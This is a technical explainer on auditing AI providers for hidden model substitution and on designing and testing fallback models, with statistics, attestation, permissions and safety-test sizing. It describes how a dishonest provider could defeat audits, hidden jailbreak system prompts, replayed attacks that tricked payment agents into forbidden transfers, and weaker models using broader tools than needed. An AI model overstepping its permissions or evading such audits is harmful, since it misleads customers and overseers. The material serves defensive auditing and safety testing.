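Suppose a provider sells model M but answers a share *ρ* of requests with a substitute, S. The probability that prompt *x* gets answer *y* is then

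P(y | x) = (1 − ρ) × P_M(y | x) + ρ × P_S(y | x)

The auditor collects *N* answers and must decide whether *ρ* is zero. A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider. Its power is the probability that it flags a provider that substitutes at a given rate. Auditors first fix an acceptable false-alarm rate, often 5%, because a test could otherwise reach 100% power by flagging every provider.

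Subtracting P_M from both sides shows why small shares are difficult:

P(y | x) − P_M(y | x) = ρ × (P_S(y | x) − P_M(y | x))

If the provider substitutes 10% of answers, the average shifts by a tenth as much as it would under full replacement. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so a test based on averages needs about 100 times as many answers as it would to detect full replacement. In general, if the provider substitutes a fraction *ρ* of answers, the test needs about 1/*ρ*² times as many.

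In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured scores of 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 62.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On 100 random questions, the larger model's score has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so an auditor can detect the 15-point drop from a full substitution. If the smaller model answers only one question in ten, the expected drop is 1.5 points, and the auditor needs about 10,000 questions to detect it as reliably.

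### Comparing a provider's answers with a trusted copy

| Method | What the auditor needs | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Text answers and the model's known scores | Recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model |
| Output samples | Many answers from the provider and from a trusted copy | Substitute only a small share of answers |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider, plus a trusted copy or earlier records | Stop returning them |
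| Rank-based uniformity test | Text answers and the model's weights | Use the real model for prompts likely to expose the substitute |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation and suitable chips | Attest one machine but answer from another, if the proof doesn't cover the connection |

Benchmarks can also miss a complete replacement if the substitute is similar enough. An 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, 0.3 points below the original, but compression can still change whether a model refuses a particular request. Asking a model to identify itself is even less reliable. Cai and colleagues often got other models to identify themselves as Llama by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

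Model equality testing compares whole samples of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy several times, then counts how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers. The test statistic is

D = (similarity within sample 1) + (similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (similarity between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, *D* should be near zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the samples many times, recalculating *D* each time. According to *AgentProv* (2026), an audit with this method flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. But when Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from an 8-bit copy, the test did no better than chance.

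Token probabilities carry more information than text. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some services return the highest ones. Cai and colleagues consider checking these probabilities the strongest software-only way to detect a substitution, though the values vary slightly with hardware and server load. Most services don't return them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter.

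The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt, so its requests can look like ordinary traffic. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent 100 ordinary prompts to the provider and generated 100 answers to each on their own copy of the model. They scored every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its words tended to fall. For each prompt, they then calculated

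r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider runs the same model, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test checks whether the 100 values are spread evenly.

The test reliably detected hidden system prompts that jailbreak the model, which matters for safety because a model with the right weights can still behave dangerously. The test was poor at detecting 8-bit compression, and Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider who knew how it worked.

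### Why honest providers get flagged

Two honest companies can run the same model and produce noticeably different text. They may choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), discourage repetition to different degrees, or add their own default system prompts. In one of Zhu and colleagues' checks, a hosting service left out the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing flagged it every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

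In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried several older tests under six ordinary configurations, such as a customer support role or a medical triage prompt with retrieved documents. Model equality testing raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials that used the correct model.

An auditor can prevent this by calibrating the test on many legitimate configurations, so that it flags an endpoint only if the endpoint's answers fit none of them. But the older tests then lose their power. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test this way. With 200 requests, neither detected a provider that substituted 10% of its short answers.

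### API-TAIL

API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues introduced in October 2026, relies on how likely the answers are under the claimed model. An honest change of temperature makes the whole batch more or less likely, while partial substitution adds a few very unlikely answers to an otherwise normal batch.

The auditor runs the claimed model locally and gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

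Here *s_t* is the surprisal of the token at position *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), and *H_t* and *σ_t²* are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model's predicted distribution at that position. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own text would normally be.

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. The test counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8. At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so a good share of those must score above 3 for the test to flag the provider.

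Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from real services. They tested 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, using short answers of up to 30 tokens and ordinary answers of up to 400. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 at every endpoint. To measure power, the probability of detecting a substitution, they mixed real answers from six substitute models with answers from a local copy of the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% of answers substituted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The table shows a selection of the results.

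| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | Power at 5% | Power at 10% | Power at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ordinary | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

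The three weak settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, the test had a power of only 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. This is a serious gap for detecting fallbacks, because a previous release is a common fallback model.

The false-alarm result also depends on which endpoints count as ordinary and honest. Mei and colleagues analysed ten other endpoints separately because they used 4-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt. One Qwen endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU. However, the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could run it on GPT-6 or Claude.

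### Closed models sold through resellers

When a reseller offers a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numerical facts that the real model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. They first measure how often the official service's answers to the same question differ, then flag a reseller whose answers differ from the official ones significantly more often.

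Their test caught all 155 complete substitutions that would save a reseller money or effort, with no false alarms in 16 controls. It also raised no false alarms under the six configurations that misled the older tests. Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test had a 95% chance of detecting budget models only when the substituted share reached 15–34%, and substitutes of the same class only when it reached 22–55%.

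Fang and colleagues then audited 28 real reseller endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers don't match the official ones, but it doesn't show why. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they priced, costs about $0.67.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) uses even simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick from a list of numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so 250 requests are usually enough to detect a full replacement. If the reseller names its fallback model, the auditor can also estimate the share of requests that model answers, *ρ*, by finding the value that best explains the mix of choices. In simulations where the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3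 with 1,000.

The test could help a customer check a promise that fallbacks are rare. But it is sensitive to system prompts: it flagged GPT-6 Sol in every audit in which the researchers added a neutral persona, even though the right model was answering.

Other researchers have adapted these audits to different needs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to estimate, before running a full audit, how many requests it will need. *AgentProv* identifies models by the tools they call, so it suits agents that write little ordinary text.

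### When the developer is the suspect

An outside auditor can't use OpenAI's official service as the trusted reference when testing whether OpenAI itself has switched models. Without the weights, the auditor can only check whether the service has changed over time. If the developer was already using the fallback for some requests when the auditor took the first measurements, the fallback's answers become part of the baseline.

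Where a service returns token probabilities, checking for changes can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. At GPT-4.1's prices, these hourly checks cost about 14 cents per endpoint per year. A provider can obstruct them without admitting wrongdoing. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of each check.

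A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works with text alone. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

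Both methods detect a change without identifying its cause, so a new server configuration can look like a new model.

### An hour-long fallback

Suppose a provider's main model is overloaded for one hour every week, and a weaker model answers every request during that hour. If a million requests are spread evenly over the week, about 6,000 go to the weaker model.

An auditor who runs a quick test once a week at a random time has a 1 in 168 chance of hitting the right hour. The chance of hitting it at least once in a year is

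1 − (1 − 1/168)^52 ≈ 27%

An auditor who always runs the test on Sunday night, when overloads are unlikely, may never reach the fallback model. Spreading 200 requests across the week doesn't help, because only about one of them would reach it, and API-TAIL needs at least six odd answers.

Hourly audits would hit the fallback, but they would also raise false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.069, the highest among the 26 honest endpoints, 168 audits a week would produce about 12 false alarms and one real one. At the more typical rate of 0.003, there would be one false alarm every two weeks. A week of these audits could require up to $26 in API charges and 22 hours of GPU time.

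Change detectors suited to permanent replacements can miss a one-hour switch even if they sample during it. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitor compares the averages of two neighbouring 24-hour periods, so a one-hour switch shifts the average by only 1/24 of its real size. The average log probability would have to move by more than 24 units in that hour to reach their threshold, a change in probability of more than 26-billion-fold. The text-based monitor sampled once a day and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

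An audit would miss some fallbacks no matter when it ran. Harmless audit questions won't normally set off a safety-triggered fallback, and an auditor who sends 200 short requests may never reach a usage limit. An API audit also can't show what happens inside a consumer app, where a provider may route messages differently.

### Proof from the hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which model produced an individual answer. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter, and some recent NVIDIA GPUs support it. The protected system calculates a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of the software and the model's weights. The chip signs a report containing the hash, and the customer compares that hash with the one published for the promised model. If a fallback model takes over for an hour, the hash changes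 or the report is missing.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token of each answer by 16%. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer need no special chip, but they take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters.

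Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Someone also has to publish reliable hashes and allow outsiders to inspect the software that runs the model, since a correct hash of unknown software proves little. The main obstacle is that providers have to offer attestation, and those that secretly substitute models have the least reason to. A provider that adopts it would have to cover its fallback servers too, or customers would lose the proof during an outage.

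## How can a fallback path be designed and tested?

An operator should first ask whether the service needs a fallback model, because Amazon's engineers have found that fallbacks often make outages worse. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson distinguishes failover, which repeats an operation on another copy of the same system, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result. By these definitions, moving a request to another host of the same model is failover, and moving it to a smaller model is fallback.

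### The case against fallback

Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's retail website had started to show shipping speeds. Each web server kept these in a cache, and if the cache failed, the server queried the supply chain database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

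Engineers can't easily recreate the conditions that trigger a fallback, so a fault in the fallback code can go unnoticed for months or years. By then they may have forgotten how the code works. The fallback also has some disadvantage, or they would use it all the time. The same is true of a fallback model, which can also give a harmful answer without returning an error, a failure that is rare in databases.

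Other engineers are more favourable to fallback. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* advises overloaded services to return lower-quality results that take less computation, though Google also warns that code which never runs often doesn't work. The delivery company DoorDash adds fallbacks because retries and healthy copies of a service can't help when the connection to it is down.

AWS recommends a degraded mode in *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, although it advises against fallback in general. It advises testing the backup path and making it much simpler than the normal one, as in the Simplex architecture. A small language model isn't simple in that sense, so its safety depends more on testing. A fallback model makes most sense when no copy of the primary model is available, the answer can't wait, and a mistake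 would do little damage.

### Alternatives to a weaker model

The safest fallback is usually the same model at another provider, but a short model name can refer to different versions at different providers. In Claude Code, for example, "sonnet" means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Platform on AWS. An operator who meant to change only the host could end up with an older model, so the configuration should give the exact version.

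Work that isn't urgent can wait in a queue. According to Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, a system that stops for an hour needs twice its normal capacity to catch up during the next hour. With only 10% spare capacity, catching up would take ten hours. A queue therefore suits an overnight report better than a chat, where the answer might arrive after the user has left.

A service can also switch off expensive features and keep the primary model. Klein, Maggio and colleagues (2014), in *Brownout*, did this with a test version of an online shop, where product recommendations were optional. A setting called the dimmer, *θ*, is the probability that a request gets recommendations. The software adjusts it at regular intervals:

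new θ = old θ + ((1 − p) / α) × (target response time − measured response time)

Here *α* estimates how strongly the dimmer affects response time, and *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how cautiously the software reacts. When responses are too slow, the last term is negative and fewer users get recommendations. The shop could serve about ten times as many users this way, and 20 times as many with recommendations switched off completely.

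A chat service could pause image generation or long research tasks in the same way, though it would probably gain less because the model itself uses much of the computing power. An operator also has to test the reduced service, since a model without web search may guess at facts it would otherwise look up.

The last alternative is to return an honest error. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* recommends failing quickly to help an overloaded system recover sooner. A good error message also tells the user what to do next. When a classifier refuses a request and the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that the developer can try directly, according to the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

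### Permissions tied to the model

A fallback model shouldn't automatically get the primary model's permissions. Claude Code already restricts its auto mode to certain models. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, older models such as Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 can't use auto mode. A session on one of them starts in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, commands and network connections.

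The table applies the same idea to a fallback model that has passed its own safety tests.

| Action | Default for the fallback model | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | May proceed | Must stop on subjects where it failed its tests |
| Reading data | May proceed | Needs approval for data that the task hasn't used before |
| Changing data | Needs approval | May proceed if software can undo the change; must stop before a permanent deletion |
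| Spending money | Must stop | A person can make the payment, or it waits for the primary model |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that applies similar rules to all its agents by default. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where they could change their own permission settings.

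A weaker model may read far more data than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could do the job. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool unnecessarily in 64.9% of tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%. When the researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in another 35 after trying two narrow ones. An outage can cause both a model switch and tool errors, so the operator should remove the fallback model's access to the broad tools instead of trusting it to avoid them.

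Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 models by replaying attacks that people had written to trick a payment agent. Where the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 tests. When a program checked every payment against the rules, there were none in 69,297 tests, and 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, but the count comes from recorded transfers, not anyone's judgement.

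This result doesn't by itself justify letting a fallback model spend money with such a check in place, because the program compares a payment with fixed rules and can't verify that the company owes the money. A fallback model that misinterprets an invoice could still pay the wrong amount to an approved supplier. An operator could allow small, routine payments if the program also matches each one to an unpaid invoice.

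Before running a tool, the software should look up the model that issued the instruction, not the one the user selected. If it can't identify the model, it should apply the strictest limits. It should also wait for the complete response, in case the model changes partway through.

Approval prompts are a weaker protection than they seem. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. Most of those actions may have been fine, but people who approve actions all day can easily miss a bad one. Operators should therefore reserve prompts for actions that matter and show the reviewer facts from the system itself, such as a list of the records an agent is about to delete.

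### When to fail closed

If a safety check is unavailable, a service should fail closed when acting without it would cost more on average than waiting:

p × L > D

Here *p* is the probability that an unchecked action causes harm, *L* is the size of the harm and *D* is the cost of the delay. Suppose one unchecked refund in 200 is wrong and a wrong refund costs $100, so each unchecked refund costs 50 cents on average. If an hour's delay costs a customer 10 cents, refunds should wait. A wrong answer about opening hours does almost no harm, so the service can answer those questions.

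A service can stop some actions and continue with others. When Claude Code's classifier is down, Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only work and return to the blocked action later. For agents that do sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to review each tool call before it runs and to fail closed if that review is unavailable. AWS usually recommends continuing through a short logging failure, unless the service needs a complete record for legal reasons.

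Failing closed makes a service less reliable. If a model and its classifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, they both work at the same time only 99.8% of the time. In a 30-day month, users would lose about 86 minutes of service instead of 43. A second copy of the classifier could recover most of the difference, as long as the same fault doesn't disable both copies.

A delay also harms some people much more than the average user. An hour without an AI assistant is a nuisance for most users, but a blind person may need one to read a medicine label, and someone in a crisis may have nobody else to talk to at 3 a.m. A service with such users needs an alternative that doesn't depend on the failed check, such as a staffed phone line or a fixed page of emergency contacts.

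### Testing the chain

The operator should first run the full set of safety tests on every model in the chain, each with the system prompt, tools, classifiers and numerical precision it will have in real use. Results from the primary model are a poor substitute for these tests, because an attack that fails against the primary may work on the fallback. Of the 2,809 attacks that Uchibeke replayed against limited lists of approved recipients, 73 defeated at least one of the 14 models, and only one defeated as many as five. The operator should also run the tests with tools failing and with classifiers switched off, to see whether the service stops the actions it should.

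Next, the operator can replay past conversations through the fallback model. Khraishi and colleagues call this a "handoff regression". The operator cuts the conversations at points where a switch could happen and has the fallback model write the next answer. Reviewers then compare it with the primary model's answer and check whether the fallback kept to earlier instructions. The test should leave out anything a real switch would remove, such as the primary model's reasoning. Testing an agent also requires a working copy of its files or database, not just the recorded results. If one pair of models does badly, the operator can block that switch or add a short instruction for the fallback model at the handoff.

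The fallback model also needs regular live traffic. Gabrielson suggests running both paths continuously and sometimes choosing the backup's response, so that engineers find faults before an emergency. A service with a million requests a month could send 0.1% of them to the fallback and get 1,000 answers to study. It should tell those users which model answered and leave out anyone who needs a particular model. The operator can also send the fallback a copy of a request and discard its answer. Users then never see a worse answer, but the operator has to disable tools for the copied request, or an agent might send the same email twice.

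A random 0.1% of traffic would include few of the long conversations in which users reach a usage limit, so the operator should draw some of the test traffic from conversations near the limit.

Finally, the operator should rehearse outages. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of reducing the load and caused a cascading failure. Google concluded that teams should fully test such measures before an emergency. Its search engineers push groups of servers past their rated capacity to check that the degraded service still works, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*.

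A rehearsal for an AI service could block the primary model at a quiet hour, then check four things:

- whether the fallback has enough capacity
- whether its tighter permissions apply
- whether users see the right model name
- whether conversations return safely to the primary

The operator can then repeat the exercise with the classifier down as well. A rehearsal during a quiet hour won't reveal every problem. Amazon's fallback worked until all the caches failed together, so at least one rehearsal should simulate a complete failure at peak load, using artificial traffic on a separate copy of the service.

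### Scores that combine two models

An evaluation can trigger a fallback. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can use Anthropic's safety-triggered fallback during a test. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records both the model the researcher requested and the model that responded for each answer, including later answers that went straight to the fallback without a new refusal. It also counts the fallbacks in each test case, so a researcher can filter for cases that had any. The count includes calls by graders, so a counted fallback doesn't always mean that a different model did the task.

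Suppose a researcher runs 400 safety tests. The primary model answers 300 and fails three. A classifier sends the other 100 to the fallback model, which fails nine.

| | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Fallback model | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Combined | 400 | 12 | 3% |

The 3% is a fair result for the complete service, as long as real users send a similar mix of requests. It doesn't describe either model alone or predict what happens in an outage, when the fallback would get all 400 requests. The models' separate rates aren't a fair comparison, because the classifier chose the 100 requests that looked most dangerous. The researcher needs to run all 400 tests on each model with fallback off, then run them again on the complete service.

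Turning fallback off can distort capability scores, because Inspect by default treats a classifier's refusal as an ordinary answer. The refusal typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Researchers can use the "fail_on_refusal" setting to record an error instead, but the first refusal will stop the evaluation unless they also use an option that keeps it running.

### How many tests are enough?

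A model that passes 50 safety tests without a failure could still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is

(1 − p)^n

To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the operator needs enough tests that a model with a 1% rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

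The operator therefore needs 299 tests. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. If the model fails once, the operator needs 473 tests in total to support the 1% claim.

Every model in the chain needs its own 300 tests, and so does every type of request the operator wants the claim to cover. A longer chain also makes it more likely that at least one model passes by luck. If three models each had a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them passed 300 tests without a failure would be about 14%.

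The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of the requests the model will receive. A model that passes 300 tests with plain harmful requests could still fail often on jailbreaks, long conversations or requests in another language. Attackers also look for requests that work, so they won't send a random sample.

Tests that resemble each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If Uchibeke's 69,297 tests without a forbidden transfer were independent, they would rule out rates above about 0.004%. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions with human attackers, and one person's attempts tend to be similar. Uchibeke therefore uses the number of sessions, which gives a limit of 3/790, or 0.38%. This caution seems justified, because two sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers that the models made without the check, so the measured rate depended heavily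 on who took part.

The calculation also depends on how many failures the judge detects. Uchibeke had two AI models read the transcripts, and one of them recognised only 64.4% of the confirmed failures. With that judge, 300 tests with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above about 1.6%, and the operator would need about 465 such tests to support the 1% claim.

### What to log and report

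The operator can check these estimates against real use only if the logs connect each answer to the conditions that produced it. For every request, the log should contain:

- the model the user selected, and the exact version and host that answered
- the reason for any switch, such as an overload, a usage limit or a safety flag
- the model that wrote each earlier turn
- which classifiers ran, and which were unavailable
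- the actions the model attempted, and whether the software allowed them

The operator can use these records to report each model's share of traffic, broken down by the reason for the switch. Google recommends an alert when too many servers enter a degraded mode. A sudden rise in the fallback model's share should also trigger an alert, because it could come from an outage, a badly adjusted classifier, or people deliberately trying to reach the weaker model.

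The safety figures need to cover only fallback periods. Useful figures include the rates of harmful answers, wrongly refused requests and blocked actions, and the share of approval requests that people rejected. Khraishi and colleagues also recommend watching the first answers after a switch. To do this, reviewers should sample fallback answers separately.

The report should also include the number of answers the reviewers read. If they read 40 fallback answers in a month and found nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 7%. The operator can combine results from several months to get a firmer estimate, but only while the model, its system prompt and its safeguards stay the same.
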